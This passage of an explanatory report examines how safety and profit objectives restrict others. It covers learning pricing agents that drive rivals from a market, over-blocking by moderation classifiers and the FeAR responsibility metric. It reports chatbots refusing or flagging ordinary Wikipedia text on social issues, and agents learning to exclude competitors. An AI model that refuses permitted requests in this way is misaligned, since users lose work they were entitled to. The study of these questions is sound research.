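A firm's demand in the next round is D plus the average market price minus its own price, so a firm that charges less than average gradually gains customers. If a firm's demand falls below its unit cost, it leaves the market permanently and the remaining firms take over its customers.

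For example, suppose all three firms start with a demand of 1. Firm X has a cost of 0.51 and its two rivals have costs of 0.8. X charges 0.55 and the rivals charge 0.8, the lowest price the model allows them. The average price is about 0.72, so each rival's demand falls by about 0.08 a round. After three rounds it is 0.75, below their cost, and both have to leave. X earns only 0.018 in the first round, instead of the 0.06 it could have earned by charging 0.755, but it has the market to itself in the last round.

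The researchers kept two firms' costs at 0.8 and varied the third's from 0.42 to 0.95. They used two learning algorithms, and in half of the 1,200 training runs the firms could see each other's demand. Four patterns emerged:

- With a very large cost advantage, the third firm drove out both rivals.
- With a smaller advantage, it drove out one and shared the market with the other.
- When costs were closer, all three firms stayed.
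- When its costs were much higher, its two rivals drove it out.

In one run, the third firm, whose cost was set at 0.51, priced close to cost at first and pushed out a rival by the third round. The two remaining firms then raised their prices. Compared with a market in which no firm could leave, firms that drove others out gained more profit after a rival left than they had given up beforehand.

The firms that left were usually the less efficient ones, and customers sometimes gained more from the early price cuts than they lost from the later increases. But the market lasted only four rounds, which gave the surviving firms little time to charge higher prices, so this result may not hold in a longer-lasting market.

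These agents pursued profit and had no safety objective. The experiment shows that learning agents can discover how to exclude rivals when this is profitable, but it doesn't show that a risk penalty would lead them to do so. Research on algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software keeps prices high without an explicit agreement, also mostly concerns agents that seek profit.

An inventory penalty on its own gives a market maker little reason to drive out competitors. If they left, their customers would bring it more orders, and more orders meant a larger penalty in the example with one-tick and two-tick prices. The incentive would be stronger if a rival's trading itself added to the maker's risk, as B's movement does for A in the two-car merge.

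## Content moderation that reduces risk by over-blocking

The risk on a social media platform comes mostly from its users, whose posts may contain threats, scams or abuse. A platform can reduce the harm by getting better at finding such posts, or by removing more posts of every kind, including many that break no rule. The second method involves over-blocking, which means removing or refusing material that the applicable law or rules allow.

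A platform that closes its comment section is withdrawing a service. But if it publishes rules and then removes posts that comply with them to meet a safety target, it is suppressing something it had told users they could do. Removing posts that break the rules is not suppression in this sense, because the same rules apply to everyone who posts.

Outside researchers can rarely see a moderation filter's safety objective. They send the filter test messages and count its mistakes, which shows how much permitted speech it blocks but not why.

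### The blocking threshold

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, gives a post a probability p of being harmful. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful post and B the cost of blocking a permitted one. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when

pM > (1 − p)B

which rearranges to

p > B/(B + M)

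If M is 100 and B is 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If B is 10 instead, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%.

If 1,000 posts each have a 5% chance of being harmful, about 50 are harmful and 950 are permitted. Leaving them all up gives a loss of 5,000. Blocking them all gives a loss of 950 if B is 1, and 9,500 if B is 10. A platform that sets B at 1 therefore blocks all 1,000 posts, and one that sets it at 10 blocks none, although both use the same classifier and judge the harm equally bad.

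Blocking 950 permitted posts to stop 50 harmful ones can be the right decision, because a post that leads to violence may well be 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking a joke. The rule goes wrong when B leaves out part of what the author and the readers lose, just as car A's penalty in the two-car merge left out car B's delay. If B is zero, the platform blocks any post with the slightest chance of being harmful.

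### How B becomes too small

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to M, so raising the platform's own loss from missed harm has the same effect as lowering B.

Laws can encourage over-blocking. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) describes two laws that fine platforms for systematically failing to remove illegal content. The UK's Online Safety Act sets a maximum fine of 10% of global turnover, and Germany's Network Enforcement Act, since largely replaced by EU law, set a maximum of €50 million. If a law has no matching penalty for removing permitted posts, platforms have a reason to lower their threshold for removing posts.

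The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) includes some protection against over-blocking. According to an answer by the European Commission's Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2026), it requires platforms to explain removals clearly and offer robust appeals, both of which make a wrongful block more burdensome for the platform. The journalist Szczepanski (2026) nevertheless argues in *DSA : Strengthening Platform Moderation* that the Act made automatic moderation stricter. Evidence from Germany suggests that a large maximum fine may not be enough to change platforms' behaviour much. Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed German hate speech no more often than hate speech in languages without a comparable law. They suggest this may be because the German authorities had fined platforms for reporting and procedural failures, not for leaving posts up.

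Advertisers may also make B too small. A company that finds its advertisement next to abuse can take its money elsewhere, but it never hears about permitted posts that the platform blocked. The closest figures are for posts that stay up but can't earn money. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 893,650 such restrictions in the EU in the first half of 2025, all automated. They include 150,071 for "tragedy or conflict" and 44,545 for debated social issues. Meta attributes the restrictions to its monetisation policies, so the figures don't show how much advertisers influenced them. Platforms also have a commercial reason to block less, because divisive posts often attract engagement.

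Internal metrics can understate the harm of wrongful blocks to the people who set the blocking threshold. Meta reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically removed content that it later restores. Suppose a wrongly blocked post does 10 units of harm, but only one author in ten complains and gets the post back. A team that counted only restored posts would estimate the average harm at 1 unit and lower its threshold from 9% to 1%. Meta warns that some restored posts were not removed in error, and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

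The rate also depends on which platforms, types of content and languages it covers. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook posts, it was 10.7% in English and ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes an effort since January 2025 to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, partly by using automated systems more selectively. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a 2026 analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. A cut that large probably reduced wrongful removals, but it may also have left more harmful posts up.

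### Better classifiers and lower thresholds

Lowering the threshold means the platform misses fewer harmful posts but blocks more permitted ones, while a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. The table uses made-up numbers for 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and sets M at 100.

| System | Harmful posts missed | Permitted posts blocked | Total cost, B = 1 | Total cost, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
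| Original | 40 | 50 | 4,050 | 4,500 |
| Lower threshold | 20 | 350 | 2,350 | 5,500 |
| Better classifier | 20 | 30 | 2,030 | 2,300 |

Both changes halve the number of harmful posts missed. If the platform published only that number, outsiders couldn't tell that the lower threshold had blocked 300 more permitted posts and the other change had blocked 20 fewer. When B is 10, the lower threshold does more harm than good.

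### AutoMod on Twitch

Streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch can filter their viewers' chat with AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that holds back suspect messages. They can choose how strict it is. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues sent more than 107,000 comments to test channels that only their team could see. The comments came from four collections in which other researchers had labelled comments as hateful or acceptable. The table gives the results at AutoMod's strictest setting.

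| Test set | Content | Hateful comments flagged | Acceptable comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real comments | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Comments designed to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Synthetic comments, mostly implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real comments with implicit hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful comments and flagged about one in six acceptable ones. On the DynaHate test set, it flagged hateful and acceptable comments equally often, which is no better than chance. The overall figures don't measure AutoMod's error rate on live streams, because the test sets are harder than ordinary chat and the figures depend on how many comments came from each set.

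The researchers also turned on one filter at a time and tested it on the kind of hate it was meant to catch. AutoMod caught 19% of misogyny, 17.5% of hate about sex, sexuality and gender, 12.3% of hate about race, ethnicity and religion, and 10.6% of hate about disability.

AutoMod makes both kinds of error partly because it relies on particular words. When Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, AutoMod caught every one. To test for over-blocking, they had a language model write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, for example to teach or encourage people. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

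Comparing those two figures comes close to directly testing a stricter safety setting, because only the setting changed. Stricter levels improved AutoMod's performance on the hate-speech tests by 1.1%, so a streamer who chose the strictest level would have blocked more permitted speech and gained very little protection.

A poor classifier both over-blocks and under-blocks wherever the threshold is, so a high rate of wrongful blocks doesn't prove that a designer set B too low.

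### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation from a large technology company. They send each comment to the company's service, which scores it for different kinds of harm. The website then decides what score is high enough to act on. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five such services with about five million queries. The table shows the services' errors on two of the four test sets: Civil Comments, which contains long and explicit comments, and SBIC, which has more implicit hate.

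| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: acceptable flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

On Civil Comments, Google's service missed almost no hate but flagged more than half of the acceptable comments. Amazon's missed somewhat more hate but flagged far fewer acceptable comments. Anyone who judged the services only by the hate they missed would choose Google's, even though Amazon's caught more than 90% of the hate without such heavy over-blocking.

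Thresholds caused some of the errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of acceptable comments but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Yet if one hateful and one acceptable comment were picked at random, Perspective would give the hateful one the higher score about 83% of the time. Its scores often separated the two, but the threshold was too high to catch most of the hateful comments, so lowering it would have been reasonable here. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers better guide customers in choosing thresholds.

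The errors affected some groups more than others. The services tended to flag acceptable comments about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 comments about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 acceptable ones. Most services also missed a lot of hate against disabled people. Both kinds of error affected LGBTQIA+ people, because the services also missed implicit hate against them.

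Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured this unevenness. For each group, they divided the rate at which a service wrongly flagged acceptable text about that group by the rate for all acceptable text. If a service wrongly flags 15% of acceptable text about a group and 10% of acceptable text overall, the ratio is 1.5. Across five services, text about seven of the nine groups studied was more likely than other text to be wrongly flagged. The exceptions were Christians and straight people.

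The reasons often followed stereotypes. Services flagged text about disability as related to self-harm, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent.

The ratio compares groups and does not measure the total amount of over-blocking. A service that wrongly flagged 90% of everyone's acceptable text would score 1 for every group, while one that wrongly flagged 2% of one group's acceptable text and 1% overall would score 2 for that group.

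Chatbots can over-block by refusing requests. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbot models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and ran the text through OpenAI's moderation service. The systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of it. GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, so newer models do not necessarily block more.

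### Hate speech that stays up

The tests of AutoMod and the commercial services used prepared text. Tonneau and colleagues studied real posts and found that the larger problem was hate speech Twitter had left up. They started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages, and the researchers checked five months later which were still online.

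Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter had suspended the author. Tweets disappear for many reasons, and hateful ones disappeared only slightly more often than others. After adjusting for other differences between tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate.

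These results are strong evidence against assuming that platforms generally remove too much. Twitter was clearly able to remove some kinds of content, yet did little about hate. But the study covers one platform on one day and doesn't show how many permitted tweets Twitter wrongly removed, so over-blocking could also have been common.

When the AI classifiers worked by themselves, no threshold caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many permitted ones. The classifiers were much better at ranking, and about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a million tweets would include about 2,900 hateful ones, and the 32,000 with the highest scores would include about 1,450 of them. In that batch, p is about 4.5%. If M is 100, a platform that had to treat the whole batch alike would block it if B were 1 and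 leave it up if B were 10.

The platform could also send tweets to human reviewers. If a reviewer always judged correctly, a review would be worth paying for when it cost less than both leaving the tweet up and blocking it. For an average tweet in this batch, leaving it up has an expected cost of 4.5, while blocking it costs about 1 if B is 1 and about 9.5 if B is 10. The platform would therefore pay up to 4.5 per review if B were 10 but only about 1 if B were 1, so a platform that undervalues permitted speech will also tend to undervalue human review.

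Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets and people review them in that order. They measured how much engagement with hateful tweets it would prevent, as a stand-in for how many people see them. With the platform's reported number of moderators, the system would prevent 24.5% of this engagement on average across six languages. Preventing 80% would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and about $21 million a year for German, both well below the maximum fines under the British and German laws. For all eight languages together, it would cost 7.9% of revenue, which is less than a 10% fine but still a large expense.

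The study's annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as hate, so human reviewers would still remove some permitted tweets by mistake. Tonneau and colleagues propose several independent reviews for each decision, and note that a platform can make a post less visible instead of removing it.

### When abuse silences people

Leaving abuse up can also limit what people can say. Hartmann and colleagues note that hate speech can suppress marginalised voices and lead its targets to leave a platform. Dai and colleagues make the same point about harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). If one abusive account drives ten people out of a discussion, removing it restricts one person and lets ten others speak.

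This loss belongs in M in the blocking rule. Suppose M is 100 without counting the people whom abuse drives away, and 200 when they are counted. With B at 10, the threshold falls from about 9% to just under 5%, so the platform should block more to protect speech. These studies rely on earlier research for the silencing effect and don't measure how many people stop posting, so they can't show how much larger M should be.

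The argument is weakest when filters block the people they should protect. Some of the posts that the commercial services wrongly flagged were replies to hate. Dai and colleagues also cite reports from marginalised users whose posts about hate speech were removed while the hate itself stayed up. For these users, a lower blocking threshold may limit what they can post without removing the hate speech that already restricts them.

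### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The DSA gives people in the EU the right to challenge a moderation decision, first through the platform's own complaints system and then through an independent out-of-court body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions within platforms, which had reversed 30% of them. Nearly all moderation enforces a company's own rules. In the first half of 2025, only about 1% of decisions removed content that someone had reported as illegal.

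The table combines Meta's figures for Facebook, totals from the largest platforms' reports in Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and figures from Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr.

| Platform | Period | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, removed posts | January–June 2025 | 2,253,559 | 35% |
| TikTok | July–December 2025 | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| YouTube | July–December 2025 | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
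| Snapchat | July–December 2025 | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| Tumblr | July–December 2025 | 8,288 | 42% |
| All large platforms that gave outcomes | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to admit them. We can't tell which from the rates, because each platform reviews its own decisions.

#### Why these rates don't apply to all removals

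Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025 and restored 786,034 after complaints, or 35% of the posts people complained about. Applying that rate to all removals would give an unreliable estimate of 8.3 million mistakes, because people who think a removal was wrong are more likely to complain than people who know they broke the rules. Complaints equalled 3.6% of spam removals and 21% of hateful conduct removals. The share of complaints that led to a reversal ranged from 12% for hateful conduct to 94% for cybersecurity.

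A platform can have a high accuracy rate and still reverse many of the decisions users complain about, as TikTok's figures show. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions, yet TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints. These figures can all be true. Suppose TikTok makes 10,000 removals and 240 are wrong. If users complain about 200 of the wrong removals and 235 of the 9,760 correct ones, and TikTok reverses only the wrong ones, it will reverse 46% of the removals users complained about, although only 2.4% of all its removals were mistakes.

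Even a small error rate can affect many people. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If 2.4% of those automated removals were wrong, about 2.3 million uploads would have been taken down by mistake.

The number of restored posts can also undercount wrongful removals, because some people don't know they can complain or don't think it's worth doing. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's concern that Meta made it hard for users to explain their appeals or support them with evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the Commission made commitments from Meta binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta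 has four months to simplify the process. Complaints may then rise even if Meta's moderation doesn't get worse.

Out-of-court cases are even less typical. By Maynard's count, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and 85.5% went against the platform. Such figures call for caution, partly because Appeals Centre Europe decides in the user's favour by default when a platform fails to supply the disputed content (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the centre requested between October 2025 and September 2026.

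Appeals Centre Europe overturned 74% of decisions in cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Not all of the overturned decisions were over-blocking. The centre's examples include satire that automated systems had removed and homophobic abuse that a platform had left up.

To estimate how many removals are wrong, independent reviewers would need a random sample of all removed posts, including those whose authors never complained. Meta audits random samples of its decisions internally, but in its DSA report it measures accuracy by the share of automated removals it later reversed.

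## Counting the actions left to others

A reviewer can sample deleted posts and check each one against the rules, but traffic leaves no comparable record of what a driver could have done. In the two-car merge, neither the crash count nor car B's delay showed that B had four fewer speeds to choose from.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have been working on a way to count such losses since 2023. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) introduced feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), the proportion of another agent's feasible actions that one agent's behaviour removes. FeAR tracks what other agents can still do, whereas the side-effect penalties tested in gridworlds tracked what the agent itself could still do. None of the Delft studies trains an agent on a safety objective, so they provide evidence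 about how to detect lost options but not about how often safety objectives cause the loss.

### From a scene to a score

The calculation needs four inputs:

- The scene, meaning where everyone is and what obstacles surround them.
- The action that each agent takes, with everyone acting at the same moment.
- The number of actions each agent could take without a collision, given what the others are doing.
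- A reference action for each agent, which the researchers call its Move de Rigueur.

The Move de Rigueur is the action a norm prescribes, such as giving way. If all agents follow theirs, they should not collide. Theories of causation often rely on asking what would have happened if someone had not acted, but that question has no clear answer on a road, where a car that stays still can also be in somebody's way. The Move de Rigueur provides a definite action to compare against instead.

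The effect of agent i on agent j is then

FeAR(i, j) = Z((n_ref − n_act) / (n_ref + ε))

Here n_act is the number of feasible actions j has, given what everyone else is actually doing. n_ref is the number j would have if i took its reference action and everyone else's actions stayed the same. The tiny positive number ε prevents division by zero. Z changes any result above 1 to 1 and any result below −1 to −1.

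In the two-car merge, A has to give way, so its reference action is to brake and fall in behind B. That would leave B with five safe speeds. If A closes the gap instead, B has one safe speed left, so A's FeAR on B is (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8.

B cannot change this score by braking in time, because the score counts every action B could take, not just the one it does take. But several of the penalties in the merging studies disappear once B has slowed down.

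In a simulated intersection, George and colleagues placed one car between a second car coming up behind it and a third crossing ahead. The car behind had a FeAR score of 0.7 whether the middle car stayed put and was hit from behind, edged forward safely, or went too far and hit the crossing car. The score fell to 0.4 when the crossing car stayed where it was, even though the car behind acted exactly as before. An agent's FeAR therefore depends partly on how much room third parties leave.

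### How the norm changes the score

Suppose instead that A has the right of way and the rule is that A should take the gap. B has one safe speed under both this reference action and A's actual action, so A's FeAR is (1 − 1)/1, or 0. The table also includes an intermediate rule, under which A should enter at a steady speed that leaves B two safe choices.

| A's reference action | B's safe speeds under it | FeAR if A brakes | FeAR if A closes the gap |
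|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Enter at a steady speed | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Take the gap | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A negative score means that A left B more options than the norm required. The Delft researchers call such behaviour courteous, and they call behaviour with a positive score assertive. If A has priority but brakes anyway, the fraction is (1 − 5)/1, or −4, which Z raises to −1. Only negative scores need this adjustment, because B can lose at most all of its options but can gain several times as many. A score of −1 can therefore mean that B's options doubled or that they grew fivefold.

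When A closes the gap, B has one safe speed in every row. Only the rule differs between rows, and changing it lowers A's score from 0.8 to 0. FeAR therefore can't be used to decide who ought to give way. Someone has to decide that first and enter the answer as the reference action.

The 2023 experiments include a reversal of this kind. Two agents stand in a lane, and the one behind moves one cell towards the one in front, which leaves the front agent five safe moves. If the norm is to stand still, the front agent should have had six, so the step counts as crowding and scores 0.17. If the norm is for both agents to move forward two cells at a time, the front agent should have had only four, so the same step counts as hanging back and scores −0.25.

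George and colleagues acknowledge that writing a reference action for every situation is difficult. A designer could also choose a lenient reference action to make a car look courteous, so a published FeAR score means little unless readers know which reference action it used.

### Continuous movement

Real cars and pedestrians move continuously rather than from cell to cell. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) therefore redefined an action as an acceleration of a given strength and direction that an agent holds for a short time. Their software divides the possible accelerations into small ranges and counts a range as feasible only if every acceleration in it avoids a collision. The formula stays the same, except that the total size of the feasible ranges replaces the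 number of feasible actions.

In one test, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. With constant velocity as the reference, the U-turn reduces the pedestrian's feasible actions by 30%, so the robot's FeAR is 0.3. The pedestrian gives the robot 10% more feasible actions by slowing down, so the pedestrian's FeAR is −0.1.

Slowing down can be more assertive than speeding up. When two agents' paths crossed, one of them scored 0.1 for slowing down and −0.2 for accelerating, because accelerating took it out of the other's way sooner. Similarly, a robotaxi that hesitates halfway through a turn would stay in other drivers' way longer than one that sped up.

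The same restriction also scores higher when the agent it affects already has few options. If A takes away two of B's five safe speeds, it scores 0.4. If a lorry behind B has already reduced the five to three, taking away the same two scores 0.67. In the 2025 tests, adding walls or lane boundaries raised the scores in this way.

### Choosing an action with FeAR

An agent could also calculate FeAR before it moves and prefer actions that leave others more room. George and colleagues tried this with eight agents at a crowded crossing. Four of them were moving around each other in a ring, and the whole group would have gridlocked if those four had been too cautious. For one of the four, the software searched through the possible accelerations and calculated the agent's effect on each of the seven others.

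Nearly every action helped some agents and restricted others, so the choice depended on how the software combined seven scores into one. Suppose one manoeuvre scores 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4 for three pedestrians, and another scores 0.1 for all three. The first has the lower average (−0.07 against 0.1), but the second has the lower maximum (0.1 against 0.6), so it is better for the worst-affected pedestrian. In the experiment, different ways of combining the scores led to very different actions.

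An agent that minimises the average score can make up for trapping one person by leaving extra space for two others. Treating negative scores as zero, as the courtesy term did with a driver's gains, would prevent this.

The test also made the agent's task easier than it would be on a street, because the agent knew exactly what the other seven were about to do. The calculation is too slow to run in real time, so George and colleagues suggest using FeAR scores to train a faster system that approximates them.

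### When several agents remove the same options

Suppose A and a third car, C, both close in on B, and either alone would remove the same four of B's five speeds. If A took its reference action, C would still be in the way and B would still have one safe speed, so A scores (1 − 1)/1, or 0. C scores 0 for the same reason, so neither car is scored as responsible for the speeds B lost.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. George and colleagues found this problem in a test in which two agents accelerated towards a third from opposite sides. The agent in the middle had no feasible action left, yet both of the others scored 0.

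The zero follows from the reasonable principle that nobody should be responsible for something they could not have avoided. If no action by A would leave B a safe choice, then A's reference action would not either, so A scores 0. The principle gives the wrong answer when two agents can each cite the other as the reason they could not have avoided the outcome.

Older theories divide the responsibility instead. In a vote, a voter's responsibility depends on how many other votes would have to change before that voter became decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives an example with 11 voters. If the vote is 6–5, every voter on the winning side is decisive and has responsibility 1. If it is 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. Similarly, in an example from *Responsibility and blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), two people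 who throw rocks at a bottle are each responsible to degree 1/2 for breaking it.

By that reasoning, A and C would each be half responsible for restricting B. They would still each be half responsible if they had removed one speed instead of four, because the method divides responsibility for an event that either happens or doesn't, regardless of how much B lost.

#### Solo, coupled and mediated influence

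A group version of FeAR from 2026 switches several agents to their reference actions at once and counts how many options the affected agent regains. Switching both A and C restores all five speeds, so the pair scores 0.8.

Blaming everyone nearby would be as unhelpful as blaming nobody, so the method identifies the smallest groups that make a difference. In the next example, which uses made-up numbers, B has five speeds, numbered 1 to 5, and the four cars around it together leave it two of them.

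| Car | Speeds it blocks | B regains if only this car switches | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | Speed 1 | Solo |
| C | 3 | Nothing | Coupled with D |
| D | 3 | Nothing | Coupled with C |
| E | 2 | Nothing | Mediated |

A has solo influence because it can free an option by switching alone. C and D have coupled influence because B regains speed 3 only if they both switch. E has mediated influence because A's presence hides E's effect until A switches. In the fourth type, mediated coupled influence, a group's joint effect stays hidden in the same way.

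The ranking algorithm first discards any agent that leaves the affected agent more room than the norm requires. It then puts the agents with solo influence and the smallest groups with coupled influence in the first tier. Next it switches the whole first tier to reference actions. Any remaining agents that now make a difference form the next tier, and the process continues. In the example, A, C and D share the first tier and E comes below them.

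The researchers also compared the tiers with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each member adds over every order in which the group could form. For the three speeds B lost, the method would assign 1.5 to A and 0.5 to each of the others. It gives amounts instead of ranks, which would help a designer divide a penalty. But calculating them requires checking every combination of agents, and each additional agent doubles the number of combinations.

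#### How much individual scores miss

In a simulated crossing with one robot and seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three of the pedestrians according to individual FeAR and all seven according to the group version. For one pedestrian, four agents had assertive influence on the group version (one solo, two coupled and one mediated), but only the solo influence appeared in the individual scores. Two other pedestrians appeared unrestricted on individual scores, but on the group version two agents restricted each of them.

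The researchers then ran 250 random cases of each of three scenarios, each with eight agents. Individual scores missed the most influences when everyone crossed an intersection aggressively and the fewest when everyone moved at random. They also missed more when the affected agent had others nearby. A regulator who scored robotaxis one at a time would therefore be most likely to underestimate their effect in dense, assertive traffic, which is where people complain about them. The agents followed fixed policies on a grid and did not react to one another, so the results are only weak evidence of how common the effect is on real roads.

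### What a count leaves out

FeAR counts every feasible action equally. Suppose B wants to keep its present speed. If A removes only that speed, A scores 0.2. If A removes the other four, it scores 0.8, even though B can still drive as planned.

Economists met this problem long before FeAR. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting options is the only way to rank sets of them by freedom that satisfies three plausible axioms, though they called this principle naive. Under one of the axioms, two people with a single option each are equally free, whatever those options are. Anyone who thinks being able to drive on is worth more than being able to stop abruptly has to reject this axiom.

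Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, finds counting profoundly arbitrary and reviews the alternatives. One values a set of options by its best option, so B loses nothing as long as its preferred speed remains. Another allows for people who do not yet know what they will want, and ranks one set above another only if it does at least as well for every preference they might turn out to have. This suits driving better, because B may need a different speed a second later if a lorry comes up behind. But it requires someone to list B's possible preferences, while FeAR requires only the locations of the collisions. This gives FeAR an advantage when the road users are strangers.

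"Feasible" actions can also include ones that nobody would want to take. Under the basic definition, an emergency stop that narrowly avoids a crash is as feasible as gentle braking. George and colleagues note that a stricter definition could exclude near-collisions or breaches of traffic law. If the one speed left to B required an emergency stop, excluding it would leave B four options under the reference action and none under A's actual action, so A's score would rise from 0.8 to 1.

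The count also depends on how acceleration is measured. The continuous version gives equal weight to equal ranges of strength and direction, so accelerations below half the maximum make up half of the total. If the software instead measured forward and sideways acceleration and gave equal areas equal weight, they would make up only a quarter. The same manoeuvre would then score lower if it took away mostly gentle responses.

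Finally, FeAR measures one moment at a time and doesn't account for how the agents got there. Suppose A edges into B's lane in four steps. Each step removes one more of B's speeds, and the reference action each time is for A to stay where it is. The steps score 0.20, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50. A ends up removing the same four speeds as before, but no single score reaches 0.8. The car that learned to probe its way into dense traffic moved in much the same way. Using a return to A's own lane as the reference action at every step would capture the whole loss.

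### Causal responsibility and blame

George and colleagues describe FeAR as a measure of causal responsibility, meaning how far one agent's action shaped what another could do. Blame also depends on what the agent knew and why it acted. A's score would be 0.8 whether it closed the gap to avoid a child or because a fault hid B from its sensors. The researchers suggest using FeAR to search large traffic datasets for high scores, then having people or other software examine those factors.

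The score would at least give those people something more reliable than impressions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) asked drivers of partially automated cars how responsible they had felt. Their answers were not related in the expected way to how often they had taken over or how far the car had strayed from its reference path. The study also cites earlier evidence that onlookers may wrongly blame such drivers for accidents, and calls for objective measures of responsibility in traffic.

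*Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) develops another candidate measure, for robots that move among pedestrians, partly because people often have to do most of the avoiding. It compares each agent's movement with continuing at constant velocity, and calculates what share of a looming collision each one removed by changing course or speed. A high share means that the agent did the avoiding, so in the forced merge B would have the high share and A the high FeAR.

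This measure also needs context. In one simulation, a robot comes up behind a slower pedestrian, Alice. If the robot steers round her, its share is 100% and hers is 0%, which is fine because she cannot see it coming. If it drives straight on and Alice has to jump aside, the shares are reversed. Probst and colleagues call the robot's behaviour in the second case completely unacceptable, although its share of 0% is the same as Alice's in the first case, when she just kept walking.

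## Measuring a bystander's lost influence

FeAR measures one moment at a time, so it can miss a loss that builds up over several moves. Empowerment covers a longer period, measuring how strongly an agent's actions determine its later states. Some researchers have proposed that an AI assistant should raise a person's empowerment, because this could help the person even if the assistant doesn't know what they want. But an assistant that raises one person's empowerment may lower that of a bystander, someone the assistant affects but does not serve.

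### Influence in bits

Suppose a person on a grid can move up, down, left or right. If each move leads to a different cell, the person has 2 bits of influence, because it takes two yes-or-no choices to pick one of four outcomes. If all four moves lead to the same cell, the person has no influence.

The general formula is the mutual information between the action A and the later state S:

I(A; S) = Σₐ p(a) Σₛ P(s|a) · log₂[P(s|a) / P(s)]

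Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, P(s|a) is the probability of ending up in state s after that action, and P(s) is the overall probability of s. If four equally likely moves lead to four different cells, the fraction is always 1 ÷ (1/4), or 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2. If they all lead to the same cell, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

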